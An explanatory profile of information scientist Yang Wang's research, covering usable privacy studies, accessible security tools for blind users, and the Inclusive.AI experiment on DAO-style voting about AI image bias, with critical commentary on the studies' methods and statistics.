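# Yang Wang: from usable privacy research to participatory AI governance at Illinois

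## Early privacy research at Irvine, Carnegie Mellon and Syracuse

Yang Wang is a professor of information sciences at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where he studies privacy, security and the governance of AI and co-directs the Social Computing Systems (SALT) Lab. *Wang appointed to Autism Data Privacy Advisory Group* (2025), published by the university's School of Information Sciences, also lists him as director of the school's MSIM programme, a master's degree in information management. For some two decades, he has studied whether people can in practice control what digital systems do when those systems affect them. He began with personalised websites and Facebook, and has more recently studied AI models, notably with Inclusive.AI, a web platform where members of the public discuss and vote on how a model should behave.

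The computer science bibliography dblp lists his papers under *Yang Wang 0005* to distinguish him from about a hundred other researchers called Yang Wang.

Wang's field is usable privacy and security, the study of whether ordinary people can understand and use the tools meant to protect them, and how to design better ones. A mathematically sound protocol can still fail to protect its users if they get one step wrong. As a doctoral student, Wang worked on a typical study of this kind with Alfred Kobsa, Gene Tsudik, Ersin Uzun and Rahim Sonawalla. When two phones connect wirelessly, an attacker can sit between them and pose to each as the other. The usual defence is for the owner to check that both phones show or play the same thing. According to Wang's research page, the team asked people to pair two phones using 11 such methods and recorded how often they succeeded, how long they took and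 how secure they felt. Comparing a PIN on the two screens was the best method.

### Irvine: a website that reconfigures itself for each visitor

Wang earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Chengdu University of Technology in 2001, then a master's (2005) and a doctorate (2010) at the University of California, Irvine. He told Stirling (2014), for *Wang Selected for Junior Faculty Achievement Award*, that his earlier research had been "very systems-driven" until a course in human-computer interaction gave him new interests. His dissertation, which Kobsa supervised, still contains a good deal of systems engineering.

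*A Framework for Privacy-Enhanced Personalization* (Wang, 2010) concerns personalised websites, such as a bookshop that recommends titles, which build a profile of each visitor and draw inferences from it. Wang analysed more than 40 privacy laws and found that they often restrict the methods a site may apply to personal data, as well as the data it may collect. The German Telemedia Act of 2007, for instance, required sites to erase personal data after each session, with very limited exceptions. Sites therefore needed a German visitor's consent to use a recommendation method that learns over several visits, but no such law applied to American visitors.

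Websites of the time had crude ways of handling different countries' privacy laws. Disney kept to practices that satisfied both the American children's privacy law and the European directive, while IBM ran separate versions of its site for groups of countries. As a site adds countries, the first approach leaves it fewer methods it can use, and the second gives it more versions to maintain. Neither approach can account for different preferences among people in the same country.

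Wang's solution came from industrial software engineering. In a product line architecture, engineers specify a family of related programs once, mark the parts that may vary, and generate each member of the family from the common plan. Wang treated a site's profiling software as such a family. Each inference method became a separate component with a logical condition, or guard, attached to it. A guard might let a component run only if the visitor has agreed to logs that span several sessions, or has stated no preference and is not in Germany. The software then works as follows:

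1. When a session begins, it collects the constraints in force, both legal rules and the visitor's own preferences, and writes each as a name and a value (country: Germany; tracking: disallowed).
2. It checks every component's guard against those values.
3. It records the results as a string of ones and zeros, in which the nth digit shows whether the nth component may run.
4. If a copy of the system with the same string is already running, the visitor joins it. Otherwise the software removes the forbidden components from the plan and starts a new copy.
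5. If the visitor changes a preference during the session, the process starts again.

Wang uses the example of an imaginary friend-finding site with eight components and three users. Alice, in Germany, loses four components because the German act forbids the site to keep her data between sessions or to combine her pseudonymous profile with data about the person behind the pseudonym. She could regain them by giving explicit consent. No privacy law applies to Cheng, in China, but she loses the three components that rely on the pages she visits because she dislikes being tracked. Bob, in the United States, has stated no preferences, but he loses three components because the site's operator has signed an advertising-industry code that requires it to get consent before merging browsing data with identifying details.

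The guards were awkward to maintain because each one mixed legal and technical conditions. Scott Hendrickson, Wang and colleagues developed an alternative that describes the law and the software separately and then links them. Wang compared the two approaches using a hypothetical case in which the whole European Union adopts a German rule against tracking people across sites. An engineer had to revise nine points in the plan when using guards, while the alternative only required copying and editing one link, which a lawyer could do without the software architect.

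Speed was the more obvious concern, since in the worst case the server would have to assemble a new system for every visitor. Wang therefore added a cache that first looks for a current visitor with identical constraints, then for one whose constraints differ but permit the same components. Nearly all the savings came from the second step, because 100 yes-or-no constraints can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, while ten components allow only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different systems. He also used a scheduler to spread the sessions over many machines. In a simulation of 3,000 sessions on one PC, the average handling time stayed below 0.2 seconds in every version except the original implementation without a cache. Wang estimated that a site with Yahoo's traffic, then about 350 new visitors a second, would need some 700 machines for this task. He extrapolated that figure from a single computer running dummy components,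 and it leaves out the machines that would do the actual profiling. He expected the scheduler and the cache database to become overloaded at that scale.

Wang tested whether people would value such a system by having 58 people from a large public university use a mock online bookshop. Half saw an ordinary site. The other half also had a panel where they could set privacy options and watch the site's inference methods switch on and off. The panel group answered 91% of the questions about themselves, compared with 87% in the control group, and 55% of them bought a book, compared with 34%. They also agreed more strongly that the site gave data protection a high priority.

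These results are weaker than they look. The purchase gap is six people, which falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The test on answers treated 1,856 responses as independent, though each participant gave 32 of them, so it probably overstates the certainty. The researchers also explained the mechanism aloud only to the panel group. The panel controlled nothing, because no inference method was running and everyone saw the same 50 hand-picked books. The experiment therefore measured the effect of apparent control, which made people disclose more. A company could presumably get the same benefit from settings it didn't intend to honour.

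Several participants complained that they could not follow the explanations of the options and methods, and one suggested something like calorie information on food. Wang's next projects dealt largely with such confusion and with people who misjudge a disclosure even when they understand the controls.

### Carnegie Mellon: regrets, nudges and opt-outs

After his doctorate, Wang spent two years as a research scientist at CyLab, Carnegie Mellon University's security and privacy institute. His main collaborators there were Lorrie Cranor, a specialist in usable privacy, Alessandro Acquisti, who studies the economics of privacy, and Pedro Giovanni Leon, with whom he wrote most of the papers below.

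In 2011 Wang, Saranga Komanduri, Leon, Gregory Norcie, Acquisti and Cranor published "I regretted the minute I pressed share", a study of Facebook posts that people wished they had not made. They used surveys, interviews and diaries to classify the regrets and trace their causes, their consequences and the ways people coped. KCUR (2013), a public radio station in Kansas City, reported that the most common regrets involved emotional content or sensitive topics such as alcohol, sex, politics and religion. The incidents that prompted the research included a British teenager who forgot to mark a birthday invitation as private and drew tens of thousands of potential guests, and a man who lost his job as a mascot for the Pittsburgh Pirates baseball team after he disparaged the team on his page. These incidents suggest why a designer would want more than a list of topics, since a mistake about who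 can see a post calls for a different remedy than a mistake about what to write.

As a remedy, the group tried privacy nudges, which are interface changes, such as a reminder or a delay, that prompt people to reconsider a disclosure without forbidding it. The idea comes from behavioural economics, where Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had popularised it as a way to help people overcome their biases while leaving them free to choose. For *Privacy Nudges for Social Media*, Wang, Leon and colleagues built three nudges for Facebook and tested them in an exploratory trial. Wang, Leon, Acquisti, Cranor, Alain Forget and Norman Sadeh published a further field trial in 2014. The trials lasted between three and six weeks and used real Facebook accounts. The researchers logged how people responded to the nudges, examined what they posted, and surveyed and interviewed them.

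Reminders of who would see a post did best. Wang reports that they can prevent unintended disclosures without greatly burdening the user. People could find the time delay, which held a post back before publishing it, both beneficial and annoying. Some participants considered the nudges unnecessary or too intrusive. It makes sense that reminders did better, because they add a fact the writer may have forgotten, while a delay holds up harmless posts as long as reckless ones. The trials were too short to show whether people keep reading reminders after months of seeing them, or whether they end up with fewer regrets.

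Nudges depend on a moment when a person is about to do something and can still stop, which targeted advertising doesn't provide because the tracking happens out of sight. In online behavioural advertising, advertisers track people's activity across websites, infer their interests and choose advertisements to match. In interviews led by Blase Ur, people found the practice both useful and invasive. The advertising industry responded to critics with self-regulation, under which anyone who objected could use a tool to opt out.

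Leon, Ur, Richard Shay, Wang, Rebecca Balebako and Cranor tested that answer in *Why Johnny Can't Opt Out* (2012). They had people set up nine major tools for limiting behavioural advertising in a laboratory. All nine had serious usability flaws that made them hard to configure correctly. The group had also measured the tools when properly configured, and found that some did limit targeted advertising to a degree. A purely technical audit would therefore have missed the usability problems. Wang took the work as evidence that industry self-regulation "was not working for ordinary people". That seems a fair reading for the tools of 2012, since an opt-out that people cannot operate is poor evidence that they have consented.

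People also had trouble with privacy controls on social networks. Wang, Norcie and Cranor surveyed users in the United States, China and India and received 924 valid responses. About a third of respondents thought the privacy settings were hard to use. The Americans were the most worried about privacy in general but the least interested in hiding their information from particular people, such as co-workers, so a designer could not have relied on their general level of worry to infer which settings they wanted.

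### Syracuse: folk models, drones and the Federal Trade Commission

Wang joined Syracuse University's School of Information Studies as an assistant professor in autumn 2012 and kept working with Carnegie Mellon on nudges. He told Stirling in 2014 that "you can't just use technical solutions" and that the problems he studied needed computer science and public policy together.

Wang and Corey Jackson designed a more personal nudge to address the privacy paradox, in which people often say they care about privacy but behave as though they do not. Their notice showed a person's stated attitude to mobile apps beside the riskiness of the app they were about to install. In an online experiment that simulated installing Android apps, people who saw this notice acted more in line with their attitudes than people who saw existing kinds of privacy notice. It is harder to say whether they would do so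 on their own phones, with an app they wanted.

The opt-out study had left open what people think they are opting out of, which Yaxing Yao, Davide Lo Re and Wang examined in *Folk Models of Online Behavioral Advertising* (2017). A folk model is a layperson's rough theory of how something works, and people act on it whether or not it is right. From interviews, the researchers identified four folk models of targeted advertising, all incomplete or inaccurate. Most participants cared more about what information a tracker collected than about which company collected it, but blocking tools such as Ghostery ask users to decide tracker by tracker. Wang concluded that a tool that let people block by type of information might suit them better. The interviews support that design idea, but nobody had yet shown that such a tool would be easier to use.

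Drones make privacy harder to control because the people below them have no settings to adjust and often cannot see the operator. For *Flying Eyes and Hidden Controllers* (2016), Wang, Huichuan Xia, Yao and Yun Huang interviewed people in the United States about civilian drones. Participants worried about both physical and informational privacy, whether the operator was a government, an organisation or an individual. They judged a flight partly by whether it took place in a public or a private space, but they differed significantly over which spaces were private, so they would interpret a rule protecting "private spaces" differently.

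Yao then led a follow-up study with drone operators, many of whom thought that sensational media coverage had exaggerated the privacy problem. The team reasoned that a safeguard is more likely to be adopted if both operators and bystanders accept it, so they surveyed both groups about eight possible safeguards. Owner registration and face blurring had the most support from both groups. Neither requires bystanders to do anything, unlike nearly everything Wang had studied until then.

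Some of this work reached the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, including much of the law on privacy. Wang gave an invited talk there on the drone interviews in October 2016. According to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' profile *Yang Wang*, the folk models research followed in January 2017 at PrivacyCon, the commission's research conference. In February 2018, PrivacyCon included Xia's survey of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who reported phishing, malware and stalking. Wang also advised Amazon on the workers' privacy. Natã Barbosa's work on predicting people's privacy preferences for smart homes went to PrivacyCon in June 2019. The invitations show that regulators were interested in the research, but not that it changed any rules.

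By 2019, Wang had spent several years at Syracuse studying how blind people log in to their devices and protect their privacy. He moved to Illinois as an associate professor in August of that year. In *Wang to join iSchool faculty* (2019), the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences quoted its dean, Allen Renear, on Wang's work with "underserved and understudied populations".

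## Security tools for blind people and the research group at Illinois

Wang calls the idea behind his work with blind users "inclusive privacy and security", which means designing protections for the widest possible range of people, including those whom standard designs exclude. He set it out in "The Third Wave? Inclusive Privacy and Security", a 2017 workshop paper, and developed it in a magazine article the next year. By his account, the first wave of security research produced technical mechanisms such as encryption, and the second focused on making them usable. In the abstract of a talk for the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *CIRSS Seminar* (2019), he proposed a third wave of designs that suit people with different abilities, needs and values.

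### The case against the generic user

Wang's *Inclusive Security and Privacy* (2018) begins with a blind librarian he calls Alex, who needed more than five minutes to log in to Gmail on a library computer. Using a screen reader, software that reads the contents of a screen aloud, Alex could not find the box for his account name. He guessed correctly that someone else had left their account open. He then had to search for a link that might be called "log in as another user", "sign in as another user" or "change user". After logging in, he had to search the page again to confirm that it had worked. Alex was an advanced user whose job included helping disabled visitors with the library's computers. He told the researchers that many of those visitors blamed themselves for such trouble and gave up.

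Wang blamed designers who had only a general population in mind. He listed the people they had neglected: children, older adults, disabled people, activists, journalists, victims of crime or domestic violence, and people from non-Western or developing countries. The last group alone is most of humanity, so the "generic" user does not represent most people. To see whether researchers also neglected these groups, Wang reviewed 13 years of papers from the Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security, the field's main specialist conference. Only about 20 of 215 papers had data on under-studied groups.

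That count shows only whom researchers had studied, so Wang relied on cases like Alex's as evidence that the tools fail the people left out. He also argued that work with neglected groups would make researchers rethink their assumptions, and that the resulting designs might benefit everybody. This seems right for the wording of login links, since consistent labels would help any visitor, but it is less obvious for passwords. A screen reader that speaks each character lets a blind person check their typing, but anyone within earshot can also hear the password.

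His programme starts by studying people's daily lives. Interviews and diaries miss incidents that the participant never noticed, such as a stranger reading a blind person's screen, so he wanted researchers to accompany participants for several days as well. Members of the group being studied would then help design a tool, and researchers would test prototypes and derive guidelines from the results. He took a rule from earlier work on accessible computing that when a system performs badly, designers should change the system rather than the user. He also raised a problem often left out of research plans, which is that a prototype may improve someone's life for a few weeks, but the old difficulties return when the study ends. He suggested letting participants keep the prototype.

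Wang conceded that designing for everyone is "very difficult if not impossible". Two people with the same disability can need different things, and a tool made for one group may not suit another. He had helped run a series of workshops on the subject, including one in 2017 that he co-chaired with Lynne Coventry of Northumbria University. He reported that the field still had no systematic method for inclusive design, and he settled for guidelines that hold for a few groups at a time.

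The field has since moved in his direction. Chatterjee, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 experienced researchers about recruiting under-served groups and wrote that recent work had made progress in moving beyond "the average user". Smirity Kaushik has written several papers with Wang, so this assessment is not fully independent.

### Twelve people logging in

Alex's story comes from Dosono, Hayes and Wang (2015), *I'm Stuck!*, a study of 12 people in the Syracuse area, eight of them blind and four with low vision. The researchers visited them at home, at work or in a library and asked them to think aloud while logging in to a computer, their email, a bank or shopping account, a social network and a phone. The team then used the recordings to divide the failed or slow logins into steps and time each step.

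Participants took about a minute and a half on average to find where to log in. A screen reader reads a page from the top down, and websites tend to put the login form near the middle, beneath graphics and text. One woman looked for her bank's "Sign In" link among Google's search results and apparently cut off the screen reader just before it reached the link. She then followed a different "Sign In" link, which led to Google account settings, and never logged in to her bank.

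Some of the worst problems arose when participants heard no feedback. One man swiped his finger across his laptop's fingerprint reader eight times, unaware of an error message that his screen reader had not read out. Another participant could not tell whether she had logged in to PayPal. She spent almost two minutes looking for her name on the page and then asked the researchers.

Several of these difficulties weakened security as well as wasting time. Screen readers say "star" for each character of a password. This hides the password from bystanders, but it also keeps the person typing from hearing a wrong key or a stuck caps lock. Alex wanted a setting to turn this off. When a website emailed one woman a temporary password that her screen reader could not read, she had to ask someone to read it to her, which revealed it to that person. Only two of the six participants with smartphones protected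 them with a password.

Alex's email login took 351 seconds, the slowest of the 12. The median was 57 seconds, so Wang opened his article with an extreme case. Logging in to computers took longer, with a median of 164 seconds. The study had no sighted comparison group, and talking through a login presumably lengthens it, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from inaccessible design. Ten of the 12 participants came through word of mouth, and nearly all were in their fifties. Such a sample is useful for identifying problems but not for estimating how common they are.

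Natã Barbosa, Jordan Hayes and Wang used the findings to design *UniPass* (2016), a password manager for people with visual impairments that runs on a smart device. Six blind people and four with low vision tried UniPass alongside two commercial products, LastPass and StrongPass. They completed the most tasks and took the least time with UniPass, and seven of the ten preferred it. The study was small and run by the tool's designers, so it is weak evidence that UniPass is better than its competitors, but it does support the more general conclusion that password managers suit blind users. Wang and his colleagues filed a patent application for UniPass.

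All 33 blind and low-vision people in a study by Alexander Ponticello used password managers, according to the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. Some did so unknowingly, because their browser or device had offered to store the passwords. Even so, Ponticello and colleagues found in *How Blind and Low-Vision Users Manage Their Passwords* (2025) that many reused passwords or chose predictable ones, partly because they did not want to depend on software they found unreliable. An update could stop a password manager from working with a screen reader, and some people kept lists in braille. Many of the other problems were ones sighted people also have. A specialised tool such as UniPass can remove the barriers particular to blind users, but it may not solve these shared problems.

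### Allies and private photographs

In 2019, the year he moved to Illinois, Wang published a study he had begun at Syracuse that put his advice about accompanying people into practice. In the study, *Cooperative Privacy and Security*, Hayes, Kaushik and colleagues shadowed people with visual impairments and their allies for two days and then interviewed them. Allies were friends, relatives and professional helpers who dealt with a disabled person often and respected them. The team found that these relationships influenced how people protected themselves daily, as did other parts of their identity, such as a second disability. Choosing the right helper is part of staying secure for a person who sometimes needs a screen read aloud, though ordinary security advice treats letting someone else see a password as a mistake.

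At Illinois, members of the group built tools that rely on such helpers. One deals with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, often by asking visitors to pick out certain pictures. Spoken versions exist, but Dosono and colleagues cited a study of more than 150 people in which both blind and sighted users found them harder and slower than visual ones. *WebAlly* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lets a blind person pass the puzzle to a trusted contact, who takes remote control for long enough to solve it.

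Ten pairs, each a person with a visual impairment and a friend or relative, acted out four versions of WebAlly, in which the helper was either a friend or a stranger and either paid or a volunteer. The blind participants liked having it as a fallback when the methods they could manage alone had failed, and the researchers concluded that it should add to people's existing routines without replacing them. Many participants also thought that using it would bring them closer to their partner in the study, but they were predicting this during a role-play, and they already had someone willing to take part with them. People without such a friend or relative would have to rely on a stranger, and it is hard to learn from a role-play how far they would trust a stranger with their screen.

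Photographs pose a similar problem, because blind people may not know that a picture they take and share includes something private. *ImageAlly* (Zhang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2023) combines AI with human help to find and redact such content. The more of this work the AI can do, the less a blind person has to show private content to someone else in order to hide it.

Researchers need pictures with private things in them to build or test an AI model for that purpose, but collecting such pictures can expose the people the model is supposed to protect. Tanusree Sharma, then Wang's doctoral student, led a project that addressed this problem, *Disability-First Design and Creation of a Dataset* (2023), with co-authors Abigale Stangl, Lotus Zhang, Yu-Yun Tseng, Inan Xu, Leah Findlater, Danna Gurari and Wang. The team collected the dataset, BIV-Priv, together with blind people. This has a practical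 advantage over using pictures by sighted photographers, who can see what is in the frame and will usually centre it.

Tseng, Sharma and colleagues later released *BIV-Priv-Seg*, a set of 1,028 images taken by people with visual impairments, in which the exact positions of private objects from 16 categories are marked. When they tested current AI models on it, the models did worst with objects that were small, inconspicuous or without text, and also had trouble recognising when a picture contained nothing private. Missing a private object is the more dangerous error, because a user who cannot check the picture would share it believing it was safe.

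A user who has found the object still has to obscure it. Lotus Zhang led a study, *Designing Accessible Obfuscation Support for Blind Individuals* (2024), in which 12 blind people obscured parts of private photos using a prototype that worked with a screen reader. One version relied on off-the-shelf AI models, and in the other a person secretly wrote the guidance. Participants ran into the AI's inaccuracies and found the task mentally demanding. Among other things, they wanted better descriptions of how the picture looked after they obscured it. The researchers recommended that such a tool leave the blind user in charge of the editing.

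### Sharma's doctorate and the turn to decisions

Sharma came to Illinois in August 2019, the same month as Wang, with a degree in information technology from Jahangirnagar University in Bangladesh. According to her curriculum vitae (Sharma, 2024), Wang chaired her thesis committee. Its members included Yun Huang, who had worked with Wang at Syracuse on the drone and Mechanical Turk studies and now also taught at Illinois. Sharma finished her thesis, *Engaging People in Ethical AI Development: Design, Dataset Creation, and Decision-Making*, in July 2024 and became an assistant professor at Pennsylvania State University the following month. She and Wang have continued to publish together (Sharma, 2025).

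The group around Wang and the SALT Lab has also worked on topics well outside accessibility in these years, including cryptocurrency wallets and the teaching of cybersecurity and AI ethics in high schools. Sharma's thesis title joins two of the group's seemingly unrelated interests. People who contribute to a dataset affect what an AI model can recognise, but they have no say in what its owner does with it unless somebody gives them a part in the decision.

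In 2021, Kaushik, Yaxing Yao, Pierre Dewitte and Wang had already studied how people regard solely automated decision-making, in which software decides something about a person without human involvement, as when a lender's program rejects an application by itself. European data protection law gives people a qualified right not to be subject to such decisions when the consequences are legal or similarly serious. The paper won a privacy award at that year's Symposium on Usable Privacy and Security. The tools Wang had studied until then do not address these decisions. Privacy settings help people withhold information, but a rejected applicant may have supplied everything willingly and now want a reason or a review by a person.

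Sharma's other main interest was the blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single operator can quietly alter it. Some groups use one to govern themselves. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, makes decisions by member votes, usually weighted by tokens, under rules recorded in blockchain software. Tokens are digital units that members can typically buy, earn or receive as a gift. Procedures differ, but a decision usually goes like this:

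1. A member writes a proposal, for instance to pay a programmer from the group's funds. Many DAOs accept proposals only from members who hold a minimum number of tokens.
2. Members discuss it, generally in an online forum or chat, and the author may revise it.
3. The software records how many tokens each member holds at a set moment, so that nobody can buy extra votes once voting is under way.
4. Members vote within a fixed period, or delegate their votes to someone else. Each vote counts in proportion to the tokens behind it.
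5. If enough tokens take part and enough of them are in favour, the proposal passes. In some DAOs a program on the blockchain then makes the payment automatically. In others, a few trusted members carry out the result.

Everyone can vote under these rules, but a few members may decide everything. If a DAO has 50 members and 100 tokens, and one member holds 51 tokens while the others hold about one each, that member wins every vote that needs a simple majority. Low turnout reduces the number of tokens needed to win. When members cast only 39 of the 100 tokens, 20 are enough, provided the rules set no higher minimum. Working out who governs a DAO therefore requires looking at how the tokens are spread and who votes, since the number of members is a poor guide.

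To fix this by giving each person one vote, the group would first have to verify that each account belongs to a different person, because a blockchain account need not carry its owner's name and one person can open many accounts. That is difficult without collecting identifying information, which would bring back the privacy problems Wang had started with.

Sharma, Yujin Kwon, Kornrapat Pongmala, Henry Wang, Andrew Miller, Dawn Song and Yang Wang published their study of these organisations, *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice*, in 2024. Sharma had been speaking about the research since January 2023, and that June she gave a talk at a blockchain camp on metrics for evaluating DAOs. At a Stanford workshop at the end of August, she proposed using DAO voting tools to let the public contribute to decisions about AI.

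## The OpenAI grant and the Inclusive.AI voting experiment

In May 2023, three months before Sharma's Stanford talk, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow. Its call for applications, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), asked each team to involve at least 500 people and to publish its findings and code. OpenAI did not promise to act on the results, and said the answers mattered less than finding better ways to reach them. Applicants could choose from a list of policy questions, including how an image generator should depict people when the prompt mentions only "a CEO" or "a nurse".

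OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries. One of the ten grants went to Sharma, Wang, Yun Huang, Jongwon Park and Yiren Liu at Illinois, Yujin Kwon and Dawn Song at Berkeley, and Sunny Liu and Jeff Hancock at Stanford. *Inclusive.AI*, the report by Sharma, Kwon and colleagues to OpenAI, explains the need for such work with the example of Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers. The app had added an AI feature that described pictures, but the feature then stopped describing the people in them. Nobody had consulted the blind users, and many protested.

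The team responded with Inclusive.AI, a platform that borrows its voting tokens and rules from DAOs, the blockchain organisations Sharma had been studying. Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2026) published the experiment that March in the journal *Scientific Reports* as *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making*.

### From a chat to a ballot

Participants signed up with an email address. The site created a digital wallet for each participant in the background and put voting tokens in it, so they did not need to know how a blockchain works.

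A chatbot then showed them a picture that OpenAI's image generator DALL·E had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". Image models tend to draw the nurse as a woman and the CEO as a man. The chatbot asked whether the participant would want the picture presented differently (yes, no or maybe) and asked follow-up questions to clarify vague answers. Participants could then compare views in a forum with others who would vote under the same rules. Those unsure how to begin could use suggested topics, which the team had developed from a pilot with 56 people.

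Finally, participants voted on a proposal called "Update Current AI Model", which had four options:

- use the current model as it is
- use additional information about the user
- track and apply the user's preferences
- add specific flags or tags to requests.

Sharma and colleagues wrote that they derived these options from participants' discussions, but participants could not submit their own proposals. This matters because the options fit the discussions poorly. Participants often asked for the model to produce several different pictures and let the user choose, but none of the options clearly offers this. Two of the four would have the model use more data about the person asking, which some participants had worried about. The team planned to let participants write proposals in later versions.

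### Two ways to count tokens

The experiment compared two voting methods. In weighted voting, which the team also called ranked voting, people divide their tokens among the options and each token counts as one vote. In quadratic voting, casting *n* votes for an option takes *n*² tokens, so 4 tokens give 2 votes and 100 give 10. The team also varied how evenly the tokens were distributed. In half the groups everyone had the same number, and in the other half 20% of participants held 80% of the tokens, as early members of a DAO often do.

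Suppose ten people share 100 tokens. Two hold 40 each and the other eight hold 2.5 each. The two large holders put everything on option A, and the eight small holders put everything on option B. Under weighted voting, A wins 80 to 20. Under quadratic voting, A gets 2 × √40 votes and B gets 8 × √2.5, which both come to about 12.6, so the vote is a tie. A large holder has 16 times as many tokens as a small one but only four times as many votes. If each person had one vote, B would win 8 to 2.

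This protection fails if people can open extra accounts. A large holder who spread 40 tokens over 16 accounts would have about 25 votes instead of 6.3. Sharma and colleagues suggested biometrics or checks of physical identity documents as a future defence, but these would reduce privacy just as they would in a DAO.

The team also argued that quadratic voting helps minorities on issues they care about deeply. With equal tokens and a single ballot, however, it can weaken a committed minority compared with weighted voting. Suppose ten people have 100 tokens each, and four put everything on A while the other six split their tokens evenly between B and C. Weighted voting gives A 400 votes and B and C 300 each. Quadratic voting gives A only 40 votes, so it loses to B and C, which get 6 × √50, or about 42.4, each. Quadratic voting helps such a minority mainly when people vote on many issues and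 can save their tokens for the one that matters most to them, but participants in Inclusive.AI had only one proposal to vote on.

### How 177 people voted

The two methods and two token distributions made four conditions, and the platform randomly assigned each participant to one. The first round had 102 people from Global South countries such as Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria. The second had 75 blind people in the United States. Each participant received $40 for about an hour.

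The table shows the average percentage of their tokens that people in each group gave to each option.

| Round | Method and tokens | People | Keep model | More user information | Track preferences | Flags or tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global South | Quadratic, equal | 26 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 26 |
| Global South | Quadratic, 20/80 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 34 | 26 |
| Global South | Weighted, equal | 27 | 15 | 25 | 32 | 21 |
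| Global South | Weighted, 20/80 | 25 | 11 | 28 | 30 | 23 |
| Blind US users | Quadratic, equal | 20 | 12 | 21 | 28 | 33 |
| Blind US users | Quadratic, 20/80 | 19 | 11 | 21 | 32 | 34 |
| Blind US users | Weighted, equal | 18 | 5 | 18 | 36 | 41 |
| Blind US users | Weighted, 20/80 | 18 | 11 | 28 | 38 | 22 |

In the first round, the voting method affected how people divided their tokens (p ≈ 0.02, meaning a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty). People using quadratic voting gave about 11 percentage points less to the option of using additional user information. About half of that went to other options, and the rest seems to have gone unspent, since the averages in most groups add up to less than 100%.

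The effect of voting method is fragile. It was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.11) when the team added a term for the interaction between voting method and token distribution. This is only weak evidence against the effect, because with the coding the team described, the result then reflects only the people in the 20/80 groups, about half the round. There was also no sign of an interaction that would have required the extra term. The stronger reason for doubt is that the second round showed no significant effect of voting method (p ≈ 0.38).

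Token distribution had no significant effect in either round in the simpler analysis. With the interaction term included, its p-value among the blind participants was 0.08. Sharma and colleagues called this significant, but it is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

These tests concern how individuals split their tokens, not which option wins. In the example of the two large holders, everyone puts all their tokens on one option under both methods, so the team's analysis would find no difference, even though one method produces a landslide and the other a tie. Sharma and colleagues did report to OpenAI that different voting arrangements produced different winners. But with about 20 people in a group, a different winner may be due as much to who was in the group as to the method.

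The number of participants is also unclear. The journal article gives 177, the report to OpenAI gives 183, and the lab's project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, gives 235. The article and the report contain the same demographic percentages, which are consistent with a sample of 184 but not with 177 or 183. In one place the article describes the 177 participants as "US internet users", which is wrong for more than half of them. All three reported totals are well below the 500 OpenAI had asked for.

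### How people rated the process

Participants rated the experience 6.23 out of 7 for being enjoyable or meaningful, and 5.80 for whether they would trust it to settle the question of bias in line with public opinion. One blind participant said of the next stage, "I am skeptical that developers will do the right thing".

The team then asked more detailed questions, some adapted from V-Dem, a research project that measures how democratic countries are. People rated quadratic voting as fairer than weighted voting by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.037), but lower on participatory democracy (p = 0.044) and civil liberties (p = 0.022). It is hard to know how people interpreted "civil liberties" in an hour-long online session, but these two results count against quadratic voting if the fairness result counts in its favour. OpenAI reported only the favourable result, saying that people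 saw methods that register strength of feeling and give everyone an equal say as more democratic and fair.

The number of tests also weakens all three results. The survey had 23 measures of the process, and the team tested them against both voting method and token distribution. With that many tests, a few p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance, and the article mentions no correction for this. A simple, rather strict correction divides the threshold by the number of measures, which gives about 0.002, and none of the three results for quadratic voting meets that threshold.

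Some of the results for equal tokens do pass. People with equal tokens agreed much less that the distribution of voting power could lead to unexpected outcomes, by almost a point out of five (p < 0.001), and they gave the process a higher score for electoral democracy (p = 0.001). So there is fairly good evidence that people prefer equal voting power to a system in which a fifth of them hold most of it, but the evidence that they prefer quadratic voting is weak. Combining equal tokens with quadratic voting did make people feel that the method gave them a meaningful voice (p = 0.003), a result that comes close to passing and would be worth testing again.

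Some of the article's claims go beyond the experiment. Sharma and colleagues wrote that quadratic voting gave marginalised people significantly more influence than one-person-one-vote would have, and suggested that the process can increase satisfaction compared with leaving decisions to a company. The experiment tested neither alternative. Every condition also included the chat and the forum. Without a group that only voted, the experiment cannot show whether discussion changed anyone's vote or made the process seem fairer.

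Neither round of participants rejected stereotypes outright, and some people thought it accurate to show a nurse as a woman because most nurses are women. Participants in the Global South were more willing to accept a middle ground between varied and typical pictures, while the Americans wanted the AI to be either accurate or open about its inaccuracy. The team treated this as a regional difference. However, the American participants were all blind, and they had more reason to want accuracy because they could not easily check a picture for themselves.

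### The case for smaller groups

In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly questioned the design of the whole programme. They read the ten teams' reports and interviewed members of about half the teams, though not the Illinois one. In their view, most of the teams assumed that participation had to work at large scale, concern a single general-purpose model, follow one procedure, and turn the views of a representative sample into abstract principles that people agreed on. They argued that these assumptions are convenient for a company but fix in advance what people may talk about.

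They preferred to start with a particular community and a practical task. In a small trial, they asked teachers in Kolkata to use ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints that the questions were too Western, and even prompted the teachers to make them. The teachers were not bothered by that, but they worried that if ChatGPT gave similar questions to teachers all over the country, students would learn to predict the quiz. A ballot the researchers had written beforehand would probably have left that problem out, though one informal session is thin evidence for a general method.

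Moats and Ganguly credited Inclusive.AI with recruiting people whom a representative sample might miss and with testing more than one procedure. They also noticed that people who trusted AI tended to rate the process more highly, and asked whether a process that relies on a chatbot can include people who distrust AI. The correlations were modest, at around 0.3, but the concern is reasonable because the team recruited only people who used generative AI.

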